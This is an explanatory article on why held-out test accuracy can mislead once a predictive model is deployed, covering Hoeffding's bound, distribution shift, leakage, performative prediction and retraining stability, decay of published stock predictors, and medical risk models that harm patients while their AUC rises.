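# Held-out accuracy and deployed performance when a system changes its environment

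## What a held-out test guarantees

Held-out accuracy is the usual measure of how good a predictive model is. A developer sets aside part of the past data, trains the model on the rest, and counts how often the model is right on the cases kept back. Deployed performance is how well the model does, and what results, once people act on its output. Developers use held-out accuracy as a substitute for deployed performance because it is inexpensive to measure and available before anyone takes a risk on the model. This is sound if the cases in use come from the same source as the past cases. Often they do not, sometimes because using the model has changed the people it scores, the records about them, or the situations that come up later.

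Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, starts from the view that machine learning depends on a single trick, splitting the data into a training part and a test part. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes predictive benchmarks, shared test sets on which many groups compare their models, as the dominant method of evaluation, now moving from engineering into the empirical sciences.

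### Training, loss and the held-out score

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will default. It has records of 50,000 past loans. Each record includes the applicant's circumstances on the day of the application (income, debts, length of employment), which are the features, written x. It also includes whether the borrower later defaulted, which is the label, written y. The bank trains a model on 40,000 of the loans. In training, a search procedure goes through many candidate prediction rules and keeps one whose average loss on those loans is low. A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction was. In the simplest version, it is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. The model's average loss on the other 10,000 loans, which are not used in the search, is its held-out score.

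When an outcome is rare, the error rate can make a model look better than it is. If 5% of borrowers default, a rule that predicts repayment for everyone is right 95% of the time but useless to the bank. Developers of risk models therefore often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Suppose two borrowers who defaulted had predicted risks of 0.60 and 0.20, and three who repaid had 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. The defaulter has the higher predicted risk in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

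A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 10% of the loans to which it assigns a 10% risk default. A model can have a good AUC and poor calibration. Halving every risk predicted by a calibrated model makes the probabilities wrong but leaves the AUC unchanged, because the applicants stay in the same order. A bank can tolerate this if it only wants to turn down the riskiest tenth of applicants, but not if it sets interest rates from the predicted risk. A model can also be calibrated and have an AUC of only 0.5, as happens if it gives every applicant the average risk of 5%.

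### Hoeffding's inequality

What the bank wants to know is the error on future applicants, which it cannot observe. It can infer that error from 10,000 old loans if it makes the i.i.d. assumption ("independent and identically distributed"), namely that all cases, past and future, come independently from one fixed distribution. Let L be the true error, meaning the model's expected error on a fresh case from that distribution, and let L̂ be its error on n held-out cases. Hoeffding's inequality, which Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, derives for students of the subject, limits the chance of a large gap between them:

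P(|L̂ − L| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerable chance of failure, δ, and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), the form that *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses for its hold-out bound. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. So if the model errs on 8.0% of the held-out loans, the bank can put the true error between 6.6% and 9.4% with 95% confidence.

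The formula doesn't depend on the model's inner workings. A network with billions of parameters and a three-line rule get the same margin, as long as the test cases played no part in choosing either one. This is why held-out tests are attractive for models that nobody fully understands.

But halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook, calculates how many cases are needed to estimate the error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. A rough calculation from the normal distribution gives 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality gives about 15,000 if the bound covers misestimates in only one direction, and about 18,400 if it covers both. Hoeffding's inequality requires more cases because its guarantee holds for any finite sample and any true error. The chapter adds that many popular test sets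 have about 10,000 cases and that thousands of papers a year present improvements of a point or less as important.

### What the guarantee rests on

The inequality is a theorem, so if a model's deployed accuracy repeatedly falls outside the margin, one of the theorem's few premises has failed.

The most obvious assumption is that the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases met in use. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) likens this i.i.d. assumption to the "uniformity of nature", the philosophical supposition that the future will resemble the past. It also treats distribution shift, which is any difference between the test distribution and the distribution met in use, as a threat to the definition of true risk itself. This is a stronger point than saying the estimate gets worse, because once the stream of applicants changes, there is no single number L to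 estimate from the 10,000 loans.

Independence between cases also matters, and a large file does not ensure it. Suppose the 10,000 held-out loans went to 2,000 customers with five loans each, and each customer's five loans always turn out alike. The test then contains 2,000 independent cases, and the margin is 3.0 points instead of 1.4. The problem can be worse if all the loans date from one boom year, because they share an economy and adding more loans from that year will not average out its effect.

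Seldin compares choosing among models by their scores on one test set to picking an archer for a competition by asking each candidate for one shot. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye and be chosen. If the list of M candidates is fixed beforehand, replacing 2/δ in the formula with 2M/δ corrects for this. With 10,000 cases, the margin widens modestly, to 1.8 points for 20 candidates and 2.3 points for 1,000. This simple correction no longer applies if a developer looks at the test score, changes the model, and tests again on the same data, because each new candidate then depends on the test set. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) therefore requires fresh data, or a method built for such reuse, whenever validation results have guided the choice of candidates. Seldin insists that whether a file is a test set depends only on how it is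 used, not on its name.

The last premise, that the score measures what matters, lies outside the mathematics. Seldin's example is a fire alarm for a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. A missed fire costs 1,500 times as much as a false alarm, so the alarm should go off whenever the chance of fire exceeds about 1 in 1,500. For a house worth 10,000,000 kroner, the threshold is about 1 in 5,000. An error rate counts both mistakes equally, and by that measure an alarm that never went off would score very well. Records from actual use can also fail to measure what matters. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the reports that California required on how often self-driving test cars disengaged. Companies chose different routes, vehicles and testing strategies, so a lower count, even if accurate,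 doesn't necessarily mean a safer car.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Textbooks classify distribution shift by which part of the distribution changes. The definitions in the first two rows below follow *Environment and Distribution Shift* in Dive into Deep Learning. The definition of concept shift follows the broader usage in University of Pennsylvania course notes, where the term means a change in the mechanism linking features to labels.

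| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of features, p(x) | The link from features to label, p(y given x) | A new branch near a university brings in younger applicants, who default as often as similar applicants always did |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is, p(y) | What each group looks like, p(x given y) | Defaults double, but defaulters still look like past defaulters and repayers like past repayers |
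| Concept shift | The link from features to label, p(y given x) | Nothing in particular | Living costs rise, and the same income and debts now carry a higher risk |

Dive into Deep Learning uses "concept shift" more narrowly, for changes in what a label means, such as when the bank starts counting a loan as in default after 60 days instead of 90.

Covariate shift is the easiest of these to correct for, because the bank can reweight the old test cases to get the right error rate. Suppose the model errs on 4% of salaried applicants and 12% of the self-employed. In the held-out data 80% are salaried, so the measured error is 5.6%. If the two groups are equally common among new applicants, each salaried case should count 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each self-employed case 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times, and the corrected error is 8%. Reweighting works only if every kind of new applicant also appears in the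 old data. If the bank has never lent to farmers, it can't estimate the model's error on them this way.

Concept shift has no such remedy. In the textbook's extreme case, the labels "cat" and "dog" swap while the pictures stay the same, so someone who sees only the new pictures cannot detect the change. Similarly, the bank cannot detect concept shift from incoming applications alone and must wait to see whether borrowers repay their loans.

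Random splitting makes all this easy to miss because the training and test cases come from the same data. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, point out that a shortcut peculiar to one hospital or period will also work on held-out cases from that hospital or period. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton gives an example based on colour in a magazine version of his essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. If the only orange objects in a collection of photographs are basketballs, a classifier that labels everything orange a basketball will do very well on the held-out photographs too.

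### Overfitting and leakage

Two more familiar faults also make models perform worse than expected, even when the world doesn't change. One is overfitting, in which a model closely fits accidental patterns in its training data. A rule that copies the answer from the most similar past loan makes no errors on the loans it was built from but many on others. A held-out test detects overfitting, which is its purpose.

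Leakage occurs when the data contain information that will not be available at the time of prediction, or when the training and test cases overlap. Suppose the bank's file has a column for reminder letters, which has entries only after a borrower has missed payments. The model will predict default well on the held-out loans but fail on new applicants, who have had no letters. Leakage makes the held-out score wrong from the start, whereas under distribution shift the score may have been correct for the cases it came from.

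### Shift from outside and self-caused shift

The table's three kinds of shift don't distinguish between causes, but for deployed systems the cause matters most. A shift is self-caused if it would not have happened without the model being used; otherwise, it came from outside.

A shift from outside can be large even between two parts of one collection. In *PairCLIP-SWA*, Nakib, Sarkar and colleagues (October 2026) trained a detector of deepfakes, here images of faces that software has generated or altered, and saved several versions of it. On 39,428 validation images, the version they would normally have deployed was right 98.43% of the time. A version made by averaging the model's weights over the later part of training came last, with 97.67%. On 10,905 images not used for training or selection, the first version's accuracy fell to 88.85% and the averaged version's to 94.76%.

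In 1,143 of its 1,216 mistakes, the favourite model rejected a genuine photograph as a fake. The researchers suspect that it had come to treat blur, noise and compression as signs of forgery, but their evidence comes partly from a sample of ten images.

Sampling error cannot explain a drop of 9.6 points. Hoeffding's margin is 0.7 points for the validation images and 1.3 for the new ones, and choosing among up to forty versions of the detector would raise the validation margin only to about 1.0. The two sets therefore cannot have been independent samples from the same distribution. The detector's use had not changed the photographs either, since they would have been the same if nobody had trained it.

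Dive into Deep Learning gives an example of a self-caused shift. Applicants in Oxford shoes default less often than those in sneakers, and the bank starts lending based on a model that uses this pattern. Applicants learn of this, and soon they all wear Oxfords. Suppose that before the launch, half the applicants wore Oxfords and 5% of them defaulted, while the other half wore sneakers and 15% of them defaulted. After the launch, the bank lends to everyone at a predicted risk of 5%, but 10% default, even though no applicant has become more or less creditworthy. This is both covariate shift and concept shift, because the mix of features and the relationship between shoes and default have both changed.

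In Seldin's example, which involves no gaming, past data can predict congestion on a network link, but the congestion does not occur if the operator reroutes traffic because of the prediction. A prediction is performative if using it changes the distribution of what it predicts. A model's performative risk is its expected error on the distribution that its own deployment produces.

Sometimes the environment changes partly because of the system and partly for other reasons. Spammers would vary their messages somewhat even without a filter, but many of their changes are responses to it. Only a comparison with what they would have sent without the filter could separate the two kinds of change.

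Before launch, the bank can prepare for shift from outside by training on older loans, testing on the most recent ones, and measuring how fast the score falls. This doesn't work for shift that the model itself causes, because data from before the launch, however recent, don't reflect that shift unless an earlier model in similar use had already produced it. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* reaches a similar conclusion about theoretical guarantees of this type, treating them as baselines rather than assurances about deployment when a system collects its data by interacting with its surroundings.

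### Deployed accuracy and decision outcome

Deployed accuracy is how well a model's predictions match outcomes once the model is in use. Even a bank that could measure this would also care about the decision outcome, which is how well things turn out for the people its decisions affect. Deployed accuracy can improve while the decision outcome gets worse, and vice versa.

Suppose the model gives 1,000 borrowers a 40% risk of default, and that figure is right if the bank does nothing. The bank offers them easier terms, and 150 default instead of 400. The predictions now look badly wrong, but the easier terms prevented 250 defaults. Now suppose the true risk was 30%, and the bank responds to the model's 40% by charging these borrowers more. Some can't afford the higher instalments, and 400 default. The model is now perfectly calibrated for this group, but the bank's use of it caused 100 defaults.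 A team that tracked only deployed accuracy would prefer the second outcome to the first.

Lipton (2016), in the original workshop version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had noticed both problems and used them to argue for models that people can interpret. Lipton wrote that accuracy and AUC give little assurance that decisions based on a model are acceptable. An employer wants productive staff, for example, but also wants hiring to be ethical and legal, which is hard to put into a score. Lipton also distinguished ordinary change, such as new products and shifting tastes in an online shop, from change caused by the model: "actions influenced by a model may alter the environment, invalidating future predictions." Credit scores are a real counterpart to the Oxford shoes. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, and the scoring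 companies FICO and Experian both acknowledge that people can manipulate their ratings.

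## Predictions that change what they predict

Lipton warned informally that acting on a model can invalidate its later predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) formulated the problem mathematically, and most later theory builds on that formulation. Its opening example is again a bank that charges risky applicants more, which makes them more likely to default. The bank's prediction is self-fulfilling, meaning that acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely. A prediction is self-defeating if acting on it makes the predicted outcome less likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route home from a concert. So many drivers take the route that it is no longer the fastest.

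### The distribution map

Ordinary learning theory assumes that all cases come from one distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace that single distribution with a distribution map, D. If a developer deploys a model with parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, then D(θ) is the distribution of cases that would arise. The map covers features and labels together, so it can describe applicants who buy Oxford shoes as well as borrowers who default because of their interest rate.

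The performative risk of a model is then

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

where z is a case and ℓ is the loss. The difficulty is that θ appears twice. Changing the model changes its predictions and also the cases that determine its score. A performatively optimal model is one with the lowest performative risk.

The developer cannot get this number from held-out data collected before the launch. Developers usually retrain instead. They deploy a model, collect the data that follow, fit a new model to those data, deploy it, and repeat. If retraining eventually leaves the model unchanged, the model is stable, meaning that it is the best model for the data its own deployment produces.

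An optimal model need not be stable. Another model might have a lower loss on the data that the optimal model produces, and a developer who retrained on that data would switch to it. The switch would change the data, and the new model could have a higher loss than the old one had.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a feature X is +1 for half of a population and −1 for the other half. Some outcome happens to each person with probability

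1/2 + 0.2X + e·θ·X

and the model predicts a probability of 1/2 + θX. The number e is the strength of the response to the prediction. If e is zero, the outcome happens to 70% of the first group and 30% of the second, whatever the model predicts. A positive e makes the predictions self-fulfilling and a negative e makes them self-defeating.

The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if it happens and 0 if not. Write a = 0.2 + eθ for the true distance from 50%. The expected loss has two parts: the outcome's own variance, 1/4 − a², and the squared gap between the true and predicted probabilities, (a − θ)². The a² terms cancel, which leaves

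PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + (1 − 2e)θ²

Before deployment, nobody has reacted to any prediction, so the rates in the developer's data are 70% and 30%. The best model for those data has θ = 0.2, and its held-out error is 0.21. After deployment, its error is 0.194 if e = 0.2 and 0.226 if e = −0.2, so the held-out score overstates the error in the first case and understates it in the second. The held-out data are the same in both cases, so developers can't use them to work out which case to expect, however much they collect.

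Retraining on the data that model θ produces gives a new model with parameter 0.2 + eθ. For e = 0.2, repeated retraining gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching the stable model at θ = 0.25. The stable model has an error of 0.1875, but PR(θ) is lowest at θ = 1/3, where the error is 0.183.

| e | Model | θ | Predicted rate for X = +1 | True rate for X = +1 | Deployed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
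| 0.2 | Best before deployment | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 0.2 | Stable | 1/4 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 0.2 | Optimal | 1/3 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |
| −0.2 | Best before deployment | 0.2 | 70% | 66% | 0.226 |
| −0.2 | Stable | 1/6 | 67% | 67% | 0.222 |
| −0.2 | Optimal | 1/7 | 64% | 67% | 0.221 |

For e = 0.2, the optimal model predicts 83% where the true rate is 77%. Its error is lower than that of the perfectly calibrated stable model because exaggerating pushes the true rate further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. The variance of the outcome falls from 0.1875 to 0.179, while the miscalibration adds only 0.004 to the error. When people act against the predictions, the optimal model understates instead, because a more extreme forecast would push the true rate closer to 50%.

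If the outcome is loan default, the optimal model has raised one group's default rate from 70% to 77% and lowered the other's from 30% to 23%. Squared error doesn't measure whether these changes are good. The example also doesn't show whether training would ever lead a system to such a gain, since plain retraining goes to 0.25 and stays there.

### When retraining converges

In the coin example with e = 0.2, each round of retraining divides the distance to the stable model by five, giving successive distances of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in a similar way whenever the loss and the distribution map satisfy conditions on three quantities.

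- The sensitivity, s, limits how strongly the world responds. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the distributions that they produce are at most s·d apart. The distance between distributions is the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The strong convexity, γ, is a minimum curvature. As θ varies, the loss must curve upwards everywhere at least as much as the parabola γθ²/2.
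- The smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss (its gradient with respect to θ) changes when the case or the model changes.

If s is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most sβ/γ.

The proof follows two different models through one round of retraining. If they start a distance d apart, the datasets they produce differ by at most sd. At any given θ, the slope of the average loss then differs between the datasets by at most βsd. Since the loss curves upwards with strength at least γ, this difference can move the lowest point by at most βsd/γ. If sβ/γ is below 1, the retrained models are therefore closer together than the original two, and repeated retraining brings models from all starting points towards the same one. For the coin, where only the outcome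 responds, γ and β are both 2 and s is |e|, so retraining converges if e lies between −1 and 1.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions does not hold. Suppose the loss is y·θ, which is linear in θ and so has no curvature, with θ between −1 and 1. Suppose also that the outcome y equals sθ, where s is positive. After any positive θ, the outcome is positive, and θ = −1 minimizes the loss. The outcome then becomes negative, and θ = 1 minimizes the loss. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small s is.

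Retraining can also alternate because the map has a jump. In another of their examples, the model is a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the number is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. One could read this as a school that offers extra help if it predicts a graduation rate below 50%, with pupils who graduate only if they get the help. If the model predicts 0, the school offers help and everyone graduates. The retrained model then predicts 1, so the school offers no help and nobody graduates. The next model predicts 0 again. Every prediction is as wrong as it can be, and no stable model exists.

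The school example is exaggerated, but the jump is realistic because people often act only when a prediction crosses a cutoff. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) describe a jump in the chance of graduation at the cutoff for intervention in Wisconsin public schools.

When retraining converges, another theorem shows that the distance d between the stable model and the optimal one is at most 2Ls/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the case changes. Because of the curvature, the optimal model's loss on the stable model's data is higher than the stable model's by at least γd²/2. Moving from those data to the optimal model's data can reduce its loss by at most Lsd. This reduction must cover the whole deficit for the model to be optimal, so γd²/2 is at most Lsd, and d is at most 2Ls/γ. For the coin with e = 0.2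 and predictions between 0% and 100%, the limit is 0.2 and the actual distance is 0.083.

### Applicants who game the model

Economists and computer scientists had already studied a special case of performative prediction under the name strategic classification. For example, a bank deploys a model, and applicants then change their features to get a better score. Each applicant weighs the benefit of a change against the money or effort it requires. The bank moves first, so its best strategy is to deploy the model that does best after applicants have responded, which is the performatively optimal model.

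Kehrenberg and colleagues consider gaming harder to deal with than the effect of interest rates. A bank might handle the effect of interest rates by predicting default separately for each rate it could offer. But if applicants change their payment patterns to suit the model, the correlations it learned from old data no longer hold.

Perdomo and colleagues simulated gaming with real credit records from Kaggle, a data-science competition site. The data covered 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted, and included ten features. The simulated applicants could change three of these: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real-estate loans they had. Each applicant wanted a lower predicted risk but faced a penalty that grew with the square of the change. The best response is then to shift each changeable feature from x to x − rθ, where θ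 is the model's weight on that feature and r is larger when the penalty is smaller. With r = 0.1 and a weight of 0.5 on credit use, every applicant reduces credit use by 0.05 standard deviations, but their chance of default stays the same.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when r was small and did not converge when r was large. In a version with only two features, the stable model for a small r was close to the optimal one. The theorem's condition for convergence was stricter than necessary. The settings imply a threshold γ/β of at most about 0.027, and only one of the values of r that the researchers tried, 0.01, was below it. They also tested a variant that takes a single small training step per round. It converged for the small values of r, even though none of the values they tried met the corresponding condition for that variant.

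The simulation uses real records but simulated responses, so it tests the mathematics and provides little evidence about how borrowers behave. Its applicants all know the model's weights and find it equally hard to change their features, so everyone's score falls by the same amount. Gaming therefore makes the model's stated probabilities wrong without changing its ranking of applicants or its AUC. Real applicants would differ in how easily they could change their features, so the ranking would get worse too.

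### Stability without assumptions about the response

For several years, proofs of convergence depended on a weak and smooth response. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed that this dependence is partly unavoidable, because once sβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. An efficient method for that problem is unlikely to exist. They also proved that in strategic classification, even a local optimum of the performative risk can be hard to find.

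Farina and Perdomo avoid this obstacle by letting the developer pick one of several models at random for each case. Such a mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. They obtain an approximately stable mixture from any "no-regret" algorithm. Such an algorithm updates its model after every round, and in the long run its average loss is no higher than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The mixture gives equal weight to every model the algorithm deployed, and the approximation improves with the number of rounds.

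The proof needs no assumption about the distribution map because no-regret guarantees hold even if an adversary picks each round's data after seeing the current model. They therefore also hold for a population that reacts to the model in a complicated way.

Suppose the school retrains each year on all past years instead of only the last one. If its first prediction is 0, the next ones are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. About half of the year groups graduate, and the average squared error approaches 0.25, compared with 1 every year under the old procedure.

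This approach can require many deployments. That is a problem for a social media platform, for example, that gathers hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can replace its model only a few dozen times a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduce the number to roughly d·log(1/δ), where d is the number of parameters and δ is the tolerated departure from stability. With ten parameters and δ = 0.001, that is about 70, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The general guarantee for their earlier method would require about a million. Each deployment shows in which direction the loss would fall on the resulting data, and the algorithm uses this to discard a large part of the remaining range of parameters. Finally, it calculates how often to use each model it tried. Farina and Perdomo prove that when δ is small, no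 method can do much better in the worst case.

They also connect the mixtures to the older theory by showing that if sβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of all the models in their mixture gives a single stable model. Their results require a convex loss, one that never curves downwards as θ varies. They construct a non-convex loss for which every mixture is far from stable. This matters in practice because a neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters.

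### What stability leaves out

A developer can check whether a model is stable by deploying it and retraining on the resulting data. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that checking whether it is optimal is much harder, because this depends on how every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce. The distribution map is usually unknown, and the only direct way to learn its value for a model is to deploy that model. According to Farina and Perdomo, all known methods for finding optimal models still make strong assumptions about the map, such as that predictions affect outcomes but not features.

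The original theory also assumes that a model produces the same distribution of data regardless of which models were deployed before it. In practice, borrowers take time to learn what a bank rewards, and a listener's taste in music depends on years of recommendations. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on the whole history of models. They still compare the deployed models with alternatives on the data that actually arrived, so the comparison leaves out the different history that another model might have produced.

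Stability also does not imply low error, and Farina and Perdomo note that a stable solution sometimes has the highest possible performative risk. This happens in a variant of the coin example where X has no effect of its own, so that the outcome has probability 1/2 + e·θ·X, with e = 0.8. The performative risk is then 0.25 − 0.6θ². Retraining multiplies θ by 0.8 each round, so the model converges to predicting 50% for everyone. This final model is stable and perfectly calibrated, but its error of 0.25 is the highest of any model. The model with the lowest error, 0.10, predicts 100% for one group and 0% for the other, which causes actual rates of 90% and 10%. Few people would want that model either, because it creates a large difference between two groups that were alike.

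The decision outcome can also conflict with both goals. The school's performatively optimal prediction is exactly 1/2, which has a squared error of 0.25, but at that prediction the school offers no help and nobody graduates. A prediction of 0.49 has a slightly higher error, 0.26, and everyone graduates.

### Stock predictors before and after publication

Real responses to predictions are difficult to measure because other things change in the meantime. Stock market records are useful for trying because they are unusually long. Finance researchers have published many predictors, which are characteristics of companies that forecast which shares will do better than others. If investors read the research and buy those shares, prices rise at once and the later gains shrink, which makes the prediction self-defeating.

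McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tracked 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 studies. For each predictor, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares with the best forecasts and betting against the fifth with the worst. The average monthly return was 0.58% during the years the original study covered, 0.40% between the end of its data and its publication (a little under five years on average), and 0.26% after publication.

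The middle period resembles a held-out test on recent data, because the cases are new but most investors don't yet know about the predictor. McLean and Pontiff compare each predictor with its own past and estimate that returns fell by 26% in this period and by 58% after publication. The 26% is an upper limit on the effect of overfitting and similar statistical faults, since some investors may have seen early drafts and started trading. They estimate that publication caused the further drop of 32 percentage points, which a test on data from before publication would have missed.

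McLean and Pontiff compared predictors with one another within the same month and found that returns dropped by 53% after publication. This comparison removes any trend common to all the predictors, such as a general fall in returns as trading became cheaper. Other evidence also suggested that investors were acting on the research. After publication, trading in the relevant shares increased, as did bets against the shares with poor forecasts, and returns were lower for predictors that relied on easily traded shares.

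Later work has confirmed the decline but not settled its cause. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, attribute only about 12 percentage points of a 50% decline to publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish results inflated by chance. The other 38 points are a real fall in expected returns, which publication may or may not have caused.

Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, studied 241 predictors in 39 national markets and found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. They suggest that barriers to trading elsewhere may keep investors from exploiting what they read. If so, the result is compatible with a publication effect that depends on whether investors can act on the prediction.

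In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) used a computer to search 29,000 accounting ratios for ones that had predicted returns in the same periods as the published studies. After those periods, the ratios from the search kept 51% of their original returns and the published predictors kept 53%. If publication were the main cause of the decline, the published predictors should have declined more. However, the search turned up many of the same themes as the published research, so investors who traded on the research may have eroded both sets of returns.

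Cheaper trading is the main rival explanation. In *Why Stock Anomaly Returns Fade*, LeCompte summarises a 2024 paper by Jonathan Brogaard and co-authors that associates 61% of the decline with shares becoming easier to trade, and a smaller share with publication. But in *Publication Effect*, Ivković and Zekhnini (2026) studied how fast prices react when companies release the accounting figures a predictor depends on. Prices moved gradually in the predicted direction before the predictor was published, whereas most of the adjustment took place within days afterwards. They take this as direct evidence that markets learn from academic research, though they describe the debate about publication's role as unsettled.

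Most of the return that these predictors once earned has disappeared, whatever the mix of causes. In *What Useful Alphas?*, Chen and Welch (2026) report that the median return of about 200 published predictors was 0.48% a month up to 2005 and has been 0.19% since. Among larger companies it has been only 0.07%, which even small trading costs would eliminate. They give both publication and cheaper trading as reasons, and say the predictors were real discoveries that investors have since "largely traded away".

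## Medical risk models whose use changes the patients' outcomes

Doctors use a risk model's predictions to decide whom to treat, and treatment is meant to change the outcome that the model predicts. A patient with a high predicted risk of a heart attack may get cholesterol-lowering drugs that reduce the risk, which makes the prediction self-defeating. But when a treatment is scarce or hard to bear, doctors may keep it for patients with good prospects, and a prediction of a poor outcome can then be self-fulfilling. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of work on performative prediction, medical researchers have observed self-fulfilling predictions in decisions about resuscitation, where they affected patients' survival.

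Hospitals often base treatment rules on a risk model because a study has found its predictions accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a rule can make patients worse off while the model's AUC stays the same or rises. The paper mentions the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which helps doctors avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects, but presents no evidence that the score has harmed anyone.

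### Harmful and self-fulfilling models

The mathematical setting is deliberately simple, with one treatment and one feature that has two values. The model therefore sorts patients into two groups and predicts each group's probability of an outcome. The outcome can be good, such as surviving for six months, or bad, such as a heart attack. Before deployment, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted probability is above a threshold. The share of patients in each group stays the same.

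Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful to a group if the group's outcomes are worse under the new treatment rule than under the old one. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high after deployment as before. The term usually means that acting on a prediction made it come true, but here it refers to how well the model separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't. A self-fulfilling model need not harm anyone, for example if doctors use it to give a helpful new treatment to patients who already had good prospects.

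The new rule changes the treatment of only one group, so only that group's outcomes can change. The AUC rises if the group's outcome rate moves away from the other group's and falls if it moves towards it, but neither change in AUC is good or bad in itself.

Suppose a model predicts survival, all patients used to receive a treatment, and the treatment helps both patients with good prospects and those with poor prospects. A rule that limits treatment to patients with good prospects will lower survival in the other group. This widens the gap in survival between the groups and raises the model's AUC. Under these conditions, every such model is both harmful and self-fulfilling, however accurate it was on past data. A high held-out score therefore does not show that the rule is safe, even if the test cases came from another hospital.

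The table condenses van Amsterdam and colleagues' list of cases.

| Who gets the treatment under the new rule | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good prospects | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with good prospects | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

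### Two constructed examples

Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital that treats everyone decides to spare some patients the side effects by treating only those whom a model expects to live longest. This excludes patients with fast-growing tumours, who tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the people it helped.

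Their example is hypothetical, and the numbers here are invented to illustrate it. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients with slow-growing tumours, of whom 70% survive for six months, and 1,000 with fast-growing tumours, of whom 50% do. Without radiotherapy, survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls to 30%. Overall survival drops from 60% to 50%, or 200 more deaths, while the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

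The 2023 preprint by van Amsterdam and colleagues includes a formula for the AUC of a model that gives only two different scores. The AUC is the average of two shares: the share of people with the outcome who had the higher score, and the share of people without it who had the lower score. Before the change, 700 of the 1,200 survivors had the higher score (58%) and 500 of the 800 patients who died had the lower one (62.5%), so the AUC was about 0.60. After the change, both shares were 700 out of 1,000, so the AUC was 0.70.

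The opposite can happen with a preventive drug. In another constructed example, a hospital at first gives nobody the drug. Of 1,000 patients with an abnormal blood test, 40% die, and of 1,000 with a normal test, 10% die. A model then flags the patients with abnormal tests, and giving them the drug cuts their risk to 10%. Deaths fall from 25% of all patients to 10%. The AUC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, so a team that watched only the AUC would abandon the drug while keeping the radiotherapy rule.

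Retraining, the usual advice when a model's performance drifts, doesn't solve either problem. If the hospital gives radiotherapy to patients with a predicted survival above 60%, a retrained model predicts 70% for the patients who were treated and 30% for those who weren't. The model is stable and perfectly calibrated, but the same patients still go untreated and the extra deaths continue. If the hospital gives the drug to patients with a predicted risk above 20%, a retrained model predicts 10% for everyone, so nobody gets the drug and the deaths return. The next model flags the same patients again, and the hospital alternates between treating them and treating nobody, like the school that offered help only when it predicted a low graduation rate.

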